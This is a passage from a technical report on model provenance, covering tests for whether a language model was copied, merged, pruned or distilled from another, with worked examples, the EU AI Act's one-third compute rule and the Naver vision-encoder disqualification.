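After 43% more training, the text no longer gave usable evidence. A different method can work with only a few hundred tokens, but it requires retraining copies of the protected model on reshuffled data. In experiments with very small models, it stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned on only 1% as much data as the original run used.

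Which models the training-order test covers depends on whose training order the examiner uses. If the developer of P's base model tests for the order of the pre-training data, P, its fine-tuned copy A and its sibling F should all match. P's owner could instead test for the order of P's fine-tuning data, which A might match but F should not, because F's developer never used that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues expect the method to work for any phase in which the developer shuffled the data, although their main experiments use pre-training, which provides far more examples to test. Testing a single phase also helps show which model was derived from the other, because a parent cannot have learned the data order from training that only its child underwent.

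The test can also match models that share no weights. A model trained from a new initialisation on the same examples in the same order would show the same trend. In a similar case from the experiments, one Pythia model was trained, according to its documentation, on a deduplicated version of the dataset, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>-60</sup>. This is strong evidence about which data the developers used, and in what order, but it does not identify a parent model. In principle the null hypothesis would also be false for a student model that picked up traces of the order from its teacher's text, but the experiments include no student models.

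The main practical obstacle is that the examiner needs the training data and its order, which few companies are willing to publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of this, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### The European Commission's one-third rule

All three kinds of test detect traces of a model's history, and none defines a point at which a retrained copy becomes a new model. European regulators have had to choose such a point for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

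The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap by treating a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative criterion is whether the modifier uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

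If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it is not. The main threshold is relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Under a single fixed threshold, training a large model on a given dataset might make someone a provider when training a small model on the same data would not.

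The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as non-binding, limited to the AI Act and subject to case-by-case assessment, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

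Llemma shows that a historical trace can remain after retraining exceeds a threshold of contribution. It has the same architecture and size as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, so the ratio of training tokens is a fair estimate of the ratio of compute. By that estimate, training Llemma from Llama 2 took 37.5% of the original compute, slightly more than a third. The Commission would expect a modification on that scale to change a model significantly, yet the permutation test linked the two models with a p-value too small for the software to represent.

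This calculation is an illustration and doesn't establish anyone's legal position. The 37.5% combines the work of two developers, one of which, Meta, also made Llama 2. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Llemma's developers contributed only part of the 750 billion tokens. A regulator would also have to decide whether their original model was Llama 2 or CodeLlama.

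A modified model that crosses the threshold is still linked to the original. If the original has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The new provider has to document only the modification, because the original provider is assumed to have documented the rest. If the modifier spends exactly a third of the original compute, the original training still accounts for three quarters of the total.

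### Historical fact or matter of degree

On one view, whether a model is derived depends only on its history. If A's developer started from P's weights, no later training can change that. The null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues fits this view because it concerns only where the weights began. History also matters for some practical purposes. Ogawa and colleagues argue that checking compliance with a licence means tracing a model's descendants to grandchildren and beyond. They also cite evidence that prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. Someone tracing such a weakness needs to know about distant descendants as well as close ones.

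The drawback of this position is its breadth. If a developer copied P and then trained the copy with ten times P's original compute, P's training would account for one eleventh of the total compute and perhaps little of what the new model can do. The new model would still be derived from P, in the same sense as a copy that someone fine-tuned in an afternoon.

The other position is that derivation comes in degrees, and that a model retrained enough no longer counts as derived. This fits the reason Nikolić and colleagues give for testing, which is that copying lets a developer avoid the cost of pre-training. A developer who spends as much on retraining as a new model would cost has saved very little. The Commission's rule is based on similar reasoning about responsibility, that someone who changes a model substantially should answer for the change.

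A threshold for retraining requires a way to measure it, and the possible measures give different results. CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did, yet the arrangement of its units had barely changed. Compute is easier to define, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect, and a small, well-chosen dataset can change a model's behaviour more than a large one. Thresholds also work badly when several developers retrain a model in turn. If ten companies each add a tenth of the original compute, none comes near a threshold of one third, although together they have matched the original run. A thief with enough money could also train a stolen model past the threshold.

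A model should not count as new just because no test can detect its origin, since a better test could later make it count as derived again. Detection also depends on the test and on how much effort the examiner makes. Shuffling the units can defeat the permutation test without any retraining, whereas the training-order test still found a trace after 2,300 billion tokens of retraining because the researchers could use 256 million tokens of queries.

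These tests can therefore support only the historical reading. They give evidence of a link between models, but any cut-off used in a licence or by a regulator has to come from elsewhere. The amount of retraining to compare with that cut-off would have to come from the developer's training records. The permutation test cannot measure it, since Vicuna 1.5 and Llemma produced the same p-value against Llama 2, although Vicuna 1.5 had far less additional training.

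## Do merged models and borrowed parts count?

When a suspect model has only one parent of interest, a test can compare the two and return yes or no. If the suspect is instead a merge whose weights are 60% model P and 40% another model, it derives from both, and a "yes" for P doesn't show how much came from P or what the other parent is. A developer can also take a single component from another model, such as the part that processes images, and build everything else independently. A test would then be positive for that component and negative for the rest.

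### Recovering the shares of a merge

The *modelDNA* tool can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It chooses which positions to sample in a weight matrix based only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

From these samples, the tool computes four signals:

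- how widely the weights vary in each layer
- the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers
- the direct similarity of the sampled weights
- the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which survive shuffling or rotation of the units

A statistical model combines the signals into a probability of derivation. At 0.90 or above, the tool returns a positive verdict and uses direct similarity to help classify the model as a copy, a fine-tune or a heavier retraining. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the verdict is "same family but unresolved". The tool returns "likely merge" only if it finds positive matches in two different families. This rule misses many merges because they usually combine fine-tunes of one base model.

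For these cases, Bin Adil and Aamir add a second procedure, merge decomposition. Each weight in a merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position. If *y* is the merged model's sample and *x<sub>i</sub>* the sample from parent *i*, then

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the parent's share. Some merging methods depart from a strict average. One of them, DARE, randomly discards part of what each parent changed in the base model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, such departures make the fit less exact without biasing the shares.

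Take two parents with only two weights each, (1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.3), and a merge with weights (1.12, 1.12). Because the shares sum to one, the first parent's share is 1 − α, where α is the second's. Subtracting the first parent from both sides gives

$$(-0.08,\ 0.12) = \alpha\,(-0.2,\ 0.3)$$

Both positions give α = 0.4, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. With about half a million sampled weights, no single α fits every position exactly, so the procedure chooses the shares with the smallest total squared error.

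The constraint matters because fine-tunes of one base have almost the same weights, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more (1 means they point in the same direction). Bin Adil and Aamir found that a fit without it returned noise. With the constraint, the fit is based on the differences between the parents, which are much easier to tell apart because separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

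The fit returns shares for any list of candidates, including models that contributed nothing. The tool therefore also measures how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{mixture}}}{E_{\text{best single}}}$$

Here *E* is the error that remains after the fit. An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards has a gain of about 0.4. A sibling that is not a merge reaches about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

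A simplified example shows how the sibling's 0.25 can arise. Suppose P, Q and F are fine-tunes of the same base, and each fine-tuning run moved the weights one unit in an unrelated direction. The squared distance from F to either P or Q is 1 + 1 = 2. The midpoint between P and Q is closer to F, because averaging halves the changes specific to each. Its squared distance from F is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, which is 25% smaller, a gain of 0.25. The fit would give P a share of 0.5 in F, although no part of F came from P. Adding the base model to the candidates would fix this example, since the base is closer to F than any mixture of P and Q.

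Bin Adil and Aamir tested the procedure on three models with documented histories.

| Model | Documented origin | Recovered shares | Gain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644, 0.356 | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Merge of three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347, 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
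| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B | About 0 | Single parent |

The tool estimates Monarch's shares to within 0.011, but Monarch's gain is below the threshold. Its developer used DARE, whose random deletions left a large error that no mixture could remove. Also, two of its parents had changed the base in almost the same way. Lowering the threshold to include Monarch would make the tool label some ordinary siblings as merges.

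AlphaMonarch's estimated ancestry shares depend heavily on which candidates are listed. When the list included its grandparents but not Monarch, the fit gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than a developer's choice. Showing that a merge descends from its parents' common base is easier. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests which of two related models is the ancestor, and its strongest configurations identified the base as the merge's ancestor in 97.5 to 100% of cases.

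Each parent's share of NeuralPipe varies by layer, so there is no single true share. In the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, one parent's share rises from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, while in the layers of hidden units it falls from 1 to 0. Fitting the decomposition to each layer separately gave results that followed the published attention curve with a correlation of 0.999. Both published curves average exactly 0.5 over the layers, but the overall fit gives 0.644 and 0.356. The difference arises because least squares gives more influence to the places where the parents differ most, so a parent's share depends on the method of averaging.

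### Finding which parts match

The decomposition doesn't work on a merge that changes the number of layers. The basic scan has a similar limitation and returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Testing the layers separately can avoid this problem.

Zhu and colleagues do so by applying their second test, the one that compares two pairings of the hidden units, to one pair of blocks at a time. The examiner gives both models the same text and records the hidden units' activations, meaning the signals that the units produce. For block *i* of one model and block *j* of the other, the statistic is

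$$\phi^{(i,j)} = \text{Spearman}\left(\text{Match}(H_g^{(i)}, H_g^{(j)}),\ \text{Match}(H_u^{(i)}, H_u^{(j)})\right)$$

where *H<sub>g</sub>* and *H<sub>u</sub>* are the signals from the two sets of incoming weights, Match is the pairing step, and Spearman turns the agreement between the pairings into a value that behaves like a p-value. The blocks don't need to have the same width or occupy the same position.

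Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, so there are 896 possible pairs. Zhu and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its p-value was below 0.0001. At that threshold, unrelated blocks would produce about 0.09 false matches across all 896 pairs. Each of the 3B model's 28 blocks matched a block in the 8B model, in the original order. The only 8B blocks without a match were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth block starting with number 11. The pruning also cut the hidden units in each block from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units kept in the first block came from across the full range.

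For Llama 3.2 1B, the test matched 13 of 16 blocks. The matches in the middle of the model fall on every third block of the 8B model, so the three unmatched blocks probably came from blocks 24, 27 and 30. However, no pair involving them passed the threshold. A part without a match may still be borrowed but changed too much for the test to detect.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines transformer layers with another kind of layer and took some of its weights from Mistral 7B. To test it, Zhu and colleagues compared individual weight matrices instead of activations. In the first block, the matrices that compute attention queries and values matched, with p-values of 10<sup>-189</sup> and 10<sup>-113</sup> or lower. The hidden units' outgoing weights also matched, but their two sets of incoming weights did not, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. One attention matrix had a p-value of 0.01, which is hard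 to interpret because eight independent comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about 8% of the time.

Labeling both StripedHyena and Llama 3.2 3B "dependent" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that StripedHyena has some borrowed matrices while every block of Llama 3.2 3B matches an older model.

### The vision encoder in Naver's model

In January 2026, a South Korean government competition disqualified an entire model over one borrowed component. The competition funds domestic AI models that could replace foreign ones, and its rules require entrants to train them from scratch. The model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, came from Naver Cloud, one of the five teams and part of the internet company Naver. Its vision encoder, which converts images into numbers that a language model can process, came from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

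Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that a developer found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the weights of the two encoders. Naver acknowledged using the encoder but described it as an "optic nerve" attached to a "brain" it had developed entirely in-house.

The science ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January. Naver's model had passed the performance benchmarks and failed only on independence, Digital Today reported. Naver told the ministry that the encoder was a small part of the model and that the company had its own encoders. The ministry did not consider this explanation because the evaluation had already ended, according to a briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

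Accounts differ on whether Naver had trained the encoder further. The ministry said at the briefing that Naver had used existing weights "as-is" for its video and audio encoders and kept them frozen, or unchanged during training. But Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), says the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that the model could learn to recognise Korean landmarks, cultural figures and text. A separate Digital Today article says the ministry found that Naver had fine-tuned the Qwen weights.

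The similarity score fits Naver's account better. An unchanged copy would score 100%, apart from rounding, and *modelDNA* scored even a very light fine-tune of Llama 2 at 99.98%. The ministry's description may partly reflect another Naver model. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a smaller system that also handles sound. Its vision encoder is trainable, but its audio encoder is taken from earlier work and frozen.

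Whether a borrowed encoder passes after fine-tuning depends on which of the ministry's reasons one applies. If Naver's fault was leaving the weights frozen, further training might have been enough. But the vice minister also said that Naver should have completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A fine-tuned encoder fails that standard too.

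Under either standard, the encoder's size doesn't matter. That makes some sense for a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, because even a small part can create dependence if the model can't process images without it. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the test should instead be whether a developer has the right to modify and operate the model independently. Naver accepted the decision and later announced its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

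### Three rules for a merge containing 5% of P

Suppose B's developer merged 5% of P with 95% of Q, another fine-tune of P's base model. If *W<sub>0</sub>* stands for the base model's weights, and *D<sub>P</sub>* and *D<sub>Q</sub>* for the changes that the two fine-tuning runs made to them, the merged weights are

$$W_0 + 0.05\,D_P + 0.95\,D_Q$$

B contains all of the base and a twentieth of what P's owner added to it.

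If any inherited part counts, B derives from P, just as an exact copy would. This is roughly how the ministry treated Naver's encoder. The rule is simple, and a copier can't escape it by merging P with other models. But it would let P's owner, Q's owner and the base model's developer each claim the whole of B. It is also hard to enforce with a test for shared ancestry, such as the permutation test. Because Q comes from the same base model as P, the test would be positive even if B contained none of P.

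Merge decomposition can separate P from Q, but a 5% share of P is easy to hide. In the simplified geometry used earlier for siblings, further fine-tuning of B would push the gain below 0.30 once it changed the weights about 11% as much as P's own fine-tuning had. With a 40% share of P, it would have to change them about 86% as much.

A minimum share of, for example, 10% would clear B. It would protect developers from claims over trivial contributions, but someone has to decide how to measure the share. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a merging method that sets a separate ratio for each tensor, or block of weights. With 20 tensors of equal size, a developer could give P a 5% ratio in every tensor, or 100% in one and zero in the rest. P's average share is 5% either way, but the second model contains a whole tensor from P. A minimum share would also have cleared Naver if its encoder was as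 small a part of the model as it said, however much the encoder contributed to the model's abilities. With a cut-off of exactly 5%, an error as small as the 0.011 in Monarch's shares could change the result.

The remaining rule is to report the parts and amounts without a verdict. For B, the report would give P's estimated share in each layer, the other candidates, and the gain. For Naver's model, it would give the close match between the vision encoder and Qwen's, with separate results for the language model. This is the best of the three rules for a test, because it keeps the measurements separate from the decision about how much borrowing to allow. It also lets a reader tell a layer with a small borrowed share from one copied whole. The estimated shares depend on which candidates are included, so a report that doesn't list them could make P look like a parent of its sibling F.

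Anyone who has to accept or reject a model still needs a cut-off. After eliminating Naver, the ministry said it would score later entries by how much of the training each team had done itself, and Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported that the ministry was considering differentiated standards. But the ministry also planned to reduce the field to two teams by the end of 2026, so even with graded scores it would have to decide which teams stayed.

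## Is a student trained on another model's answers derived from it?

Comparing weights can't link suspect C to P, because C's developer started from a new initialisation and trained it on P's answers. The permutation test, for example, would miss C because shuffling P's hidden units doesn't change P's answers. Any shuffled version of P would have produced the same training set and the same student, so P's weights are no closer to C's than the shuffled versions' weights are.

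Many students are existing open-weight models fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, because this is cheaper than training from random values. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models this way, on answers from its reasoning model R1. Comparing weights would reveal only their base models, not R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the ancestry of a model's weights and the identity of its teacher as separate problems. Researchers who study language-model students also fine-tune existing models, so they have not tested a student like C, which starts from random values.

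### What passes from teacher to student

A student learns to predict its teacher's answers token by token, so it picks up the teacher's way of writing along with the content. Some habits are easy to spot. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 200 maths answers from Llama 3.3 70B and found numbered step headings in all of them, about seven per answer. Jang and colleagues compared several models' answers to a problem about wilted flowers. Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote "let me" as it rechecked its reading of the question, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote clipped notes such as "Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers."

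Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether such habits can identify a teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old model, on answers from one of five newer models, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's text. Obvious approaches, such as measuring word similarity, failed. On one set of questions, the answers from a student of Llama 3 8B had a similarity of 0.54 with its teacher's answers and 0.56 with those of two other candidates. Choosing the candidate that assigned the student's text the highest probability didn't work either.

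Grammar was more informative. The researchers used software to label each word with its part of speech, so "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier on the 50 most common sequences of four labels in the teachers' answers. It identified a student's teacher correctly 51 to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. This is clear evidence that students pick up habits from their teachers, but the error rate is far too high to support an accusation.

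An examiner with the student's weights can look for better evidence than ordinary text. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the weights to generate inputs that the student classifies with high confidence, then check which candidate teacher responds to them most similarly. With 100 inputs and four candidate teachers, two versions of this method found the right teacher for 87% and 89% of students on a dataset of small images. The method became unreliable when the student's training weighted the teacher's outputs less than the correct labels. Shi and colleagues tested only image classifiers and image generators, and left language models to future work.

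### DistillDetect and the fall in the student's loss

For language models, Rawat and colleagues use the probabilities that the student assigns to each candidate teacher's answers. Their method, DistillDetect, also needs a reference model, which is an earlier version of the student, ideally from before the distillation. It works as follows:

1. The examiner takes about 200 public prompts, which don't have to be the ones the student's developer used.
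2. Each candidate teacher answers them, and the examiner cuts the answers to 2,048 tokens.
3. The examiner computes the loss of both the student and the reference model on every answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token, averaged over the answer, so a lower loss means better prediction.
4. The score for each answer is the fall in loss from the reference model to the student. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

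If *y<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>* is candidate *k*'s answer to prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, and ℓ<sub>R</sub> and ℓ<sub>S</sub> are the losses of the reference model and the student, the score is

$$f_{i,k} = \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)})$$

Take an invented case with two candidates, X and Y, where X is the real teacher.

| Candidate | Reference model's loss | Student's loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
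| X | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The fall in loss points to X. The student's typical confidence in the next token rose from 33 to 45% on X's answers, but only from 47 to 50% on Y's. An examiner who looked only at the student's loss after distillation, a method called raw likelihood, would pick Y, because the loss is 0.70 on Y's answers and 0.80 on X's. But Y's answers were already easy to predict before the distillation, perhaps because Y writes in short, plain sentences.

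Rawat and colleagues trained their own students so that they would know each one's true teacher. They combined four small base models, three teachers and two sets of maths prompts to make 24 students, each trained on about 1,000 answers, and kept the 19 whose maths scores improved. The candidates were the three teachers and a fourth model that had not been used in the training. DistillDetect picked the right teacher for all 19 students, while raw likelihood did so for only two. The result was the same when the examiner's prompts were about programming instead of maths. In a separate run with one of the base models, the right teacher already ranked first after 32 training examples.

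Unusual instructions made the teacher harder to identify. When Llama 3.3 70B answered in a special format that changes its style, DistillDetect identified it as the teacher for two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers beforehand raised this to three.

DistillDetect also worked on seven public models whose training the researchers had not controlled. For each one, it picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates. Six of the models were DeepSeek's own students of R1, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, a research model trained on R1's answers.

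This success depended on access to R1's reasoning. R1 writes out a long chain of thought before its final answer, and when the researchers scored only the final answers, DistillDetect didn't identify R1 for any of the seven. On one set of prompts, R1's full outputs averaged 5,086 words and its final answers 284, so scoring only the final answers left out most of the text that the students had learned to imitate.

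Many developers of closed models show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which limits what an outside examiner can compare. The owner has the full reasoning, but a student can't have learned from it if the student's developer never saw it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a student trained only on final answers, but DistillDetect identified Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students among the 19. The problem may therefore be the mismatch between what the student learned from and what the examiner scored, rather than the absence of reasoning.

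Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher is harder than picking the best one from a list. Rawat and colleagues decide by using the gap between the two highest average scores, which is 0.25 in the invented case. The gap must be significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts, with the same candidate in first place both times. With a threshold fitted to students of the same three teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 taught by reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama. It made no false detections when the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates. When they fitted the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19.

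### SCOUT and sentence structure

DistillDetect's reference model can be hard to obtain. A developer may never publish the version that existed before distillation, and other developers may retrain the student after its release. An examiner could then mistakenly use a reference model that has already learned from the teacher. In the invented case, such a model's loss on X's answers would be about 0.80, so the examiner would not see the fall that identifies X.

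Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation. It uses only answers that the student and the candidates write now to the same prompts. Like Wadhwa's method, it replaces words with their parts of speech, and it counts sequences of three to five of these labels in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. A candidate's profile is the average of these counts over all its answers. SCOUT then discards the 15% of sequences whose frequency differs least between candidates, because they don't help tell the candidates apart.

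The next step is to measure the distance δ<sub>i</sub>(*S*, *T<sub>k</sub>*) between the student's answer to prompt *i* and candidate *k*'s profile. Some candidates have such ordinary styles that almost every model is close to them. SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how far the other candidates are from the same profile. If μ<sub>i</sub>(*T<sub>k</sub>*) is their average distance on prompt *i* and σ(*T<sub>k</sub>*) the spread of their distances over all prompts, the score over *N* prompts is

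$$Z(S, T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i(S, T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)}{\sigma(T_k)}$$

SCOUT picks the model with the lowest score as the teacher. Suppose a student's average distance is 0.40 from X's profile and 0.35 from Y's, so Y looks closer. If the other candidates average 0.60 from X with a spread of 0.10, X's score is (0.40 − 0.60)/0.10 = −2.0. If they average 0.38 from Y with a spread of 0.05, Y's score is −0.6. SCOUT therefore picks X, because the student is unusually close to X but not to Y. DistillDetect makes a similar correction, but uses the student's past instead of the other candidates.

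SCOUT abstains, naming no teacher, if the gap between the two lowest scores (1.4 in this example) is below a threshold fitted on other students. Of 19 maths students like those in the DistillDetect experiments, SCOUT detected 18 when the teacher was among the candidates and none when it wasn't. Of 19 students trained on conversations, it detected 15, again with no false detections.

The main experiment covers 12 public models that various groups made by retraining two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of the 12 received no further answers from R1. Most of the retraining was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it text to imitate. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1 when choosing among ten candidates.

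| Prompts | DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | DistillDetect, reference already distilled | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first set | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Maths, second set | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversation, first set | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Conversation, second set | 4 | 2 | 12 |

DistillDetect did as well as SCOUT on maths when it used the original base models as references. When it used the R1 students instead, it mainly measured the effects of the later retraining and identified R1 in only 3 of the 12 cases. SCOUT also traced the two R1 students to R1, and it matched their base models, which had never learned from R1, to other candidates.

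SCOUT's perfect score on conversation depends on how many sequences it discards. On the first set of conversation prompts, it traced only 1 of the 12 models to R1, both when it discarded none and when it discarded 25%. On maths, it traced all 12 throughout this range. Jang and colleagues used 15% in all their main experiments and found that values between 10 and 15% worked well, but an examiner with other candidates or prompts can't assume the same range will work.

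### Missing, related and later teachers

These methods need no planted mark, but they depend heavily on the list of candidate teachers. Wadhwa and colleagues assume that the real teacher is on the list. DistillDetect and SCOUT can return a result without naming a teacher, but neither can identify a teacher that isn't listed.

Resemblance to a candidate can also have other causes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a method called ATLAS to recognise the writing of the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families. For six public students with documented teachers, ATLAS attributed between 63 and 94% of each student's texts to its teacher's family. Some widely used models with no documented teacher matched a family just as strongly, at up to 94%. Ko and colleagues treat these matches as exploratory and report only which family each model most resembles, without assuming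 that its developer used distillation.

A student's teacher is harder to identify when the candidates include the teacher's other students. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of R1 against ten candidates and identified R1 for all seven. When they added each student's six fellow students to the candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven, because students of the same teacher write alike. DistillDetect, which used references from before the distillation, still picked R1 for six. If C's developer had trained C on answers from a student of P, an examiner with only C's text might well name P by mistake.

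Later training on another teacher's answers can hide the original teacher. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students again on 800 answers from a new teacher, in 36 combinations. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 combinations after 80 answers and in all 36 after 200. In a separate set of 18 combinations with 1,000 new answers each, the researchers removed the new teacher from the candidates to test whether SCOUT would identify the original one. By the end of training, it did so in 6 of 18, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

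Someone could therefore hide a student's original teacher with a modest amount of extra training, though this sometimes makes the student less accurate. Switching to a weaker teacher cut the students' median accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points, while switching to a stronger one raised it by 14.3 points on both.

Abstention is therefore no evidence of innocence. Jang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method based only on a model's present outputs. Suppose an examiner has to decide between two possible training histories, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, that are equally likely beforehand. The accuracy can be at most

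$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_{h_1}, P_{h_2})}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the two histories' outputs differ in distribution. If it is 0.1, no examiner can be right more than 55% of the time. If the outputs don't differ at all, the examiner can only guess.

An owner who suspects one particular model doesn't need the list of candidates. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 independent models on reference answers from a dataset, then check which group the suspect resembles. Ranking the suspect against the independent models gives a p-value, which can be as low as 1/51 (about 0.02). In their small study, with a Qwen teacher and Llama students, the test flagged every student and no independent model. It still flagged students trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, although their scores were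 closer to those of the independent models.

The test depends on strong assumptions. The owner needs logs of the questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, and must know how the developer trained the suspect. The independent models in the study learned from reference answers, so the study doesn't show whether the test would wrongly flag a student of another teacher. Training 100 comparison models could be very expensive if the suspect is large.

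### Capability without weights

The main reason to call C derived is that its developer obtained some of P's abilities without paying to develop them. One of the students that Rawat and colleagues trained, a small Qwen model, improved from 39.8% to 53.4% on a competition maths benchmark after training on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B. The same number of answers from Llama 3.3 70B raised its score only to 42.6%, so much of the gain depended on the choice of teacher.

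Other gains depended much less on which teacher was used. A small model from Google's Gemma family rose from 38% on simpler maths problems to between 51% and 53% with each of the three teachers. A student like this may have learned mainly how to lay out a solution, which any competent teacher could have shown it. The figures also leave out the five students that didn't improve enough to be kept. A student's improvement therefore doesn't measure what it took from one particular teacher.

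On the other side, C contains none of P's weights, and training adjusts C to predict the next token in the same way whether the text comes from P, a textbook or an internet forum. People don't call a language model a derived version of a textbook it learned from.

A defender of the broader scope can reply that C may take P's customers, while a textbook doesn't compete with the model that learns from it. The defender can add that P can produce worked solutions on demand for exactly the skills C lacks. But human tutors could write such solutions too, and a model trained on those solutions would not be derived from the tutors, even if it later competed with them for work. Any complaint the tutors had would be about the terms on which they sold their work. P's owner is in a similar position, and whether C's developer broke an agreement is a matter for licences and the law.

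Counting every model trained on another model's answers as derived would also make the category very wide. The instruction data for Dream-7B, a public language model, included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that its writing had become more like both models' writing. Dream-7B would therefore count as derived from the models of two competing companies. Suspect D, whose developer picked up some of P's answers by accident, would also count as derived, as would probably many other models trained on recent web text. Requiring a minimum amount would exclude such cases, but the minimum would have to apply to either the number of answers or their effect, and the Gemma and Qwen results show that these can differ widely.

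Describing C as trained on P's answers is more accurate than giving it the same label as A, the fine-tuned copy. This description keeps distillation within the scope of ownership tests without suggesting that C contains part of P. It also fits the evidence better, because DistillDetect and SCOUT detect a teacher's style, while the case for calling students derived rests on capability, and a student can have one without the other. DistillDetect identified teachers after 32 answers, when the student had seen only about 3% of its training data. A second teacher's style can also replace the first's, and Jang and colleagues could not tell whether the abilities learned from the first teacher remained.

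An owner who claims that C took something valuable therefore needs evidence beyond a positive test, such as records of how many answers C's developer collected and what they covered. The same evidence would help distinguish C from D. The experiments on language models all used deliberate fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, so they don't show whether either method would detect a few of P's conversations scattered through a large web dataset.

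## Who is caught by a mark that passes through a model's outputs?

DistillDetect and SCOUT rely on natural traits of P's answers. P's owner can instead plant a watermark in the answers before anyone collects them, so that a model trained on them picks up some of the pattern. Because the pattern depends on the owner's secret key, a model that merely writes like P should match it only by chance.

### Watermark radioactivity

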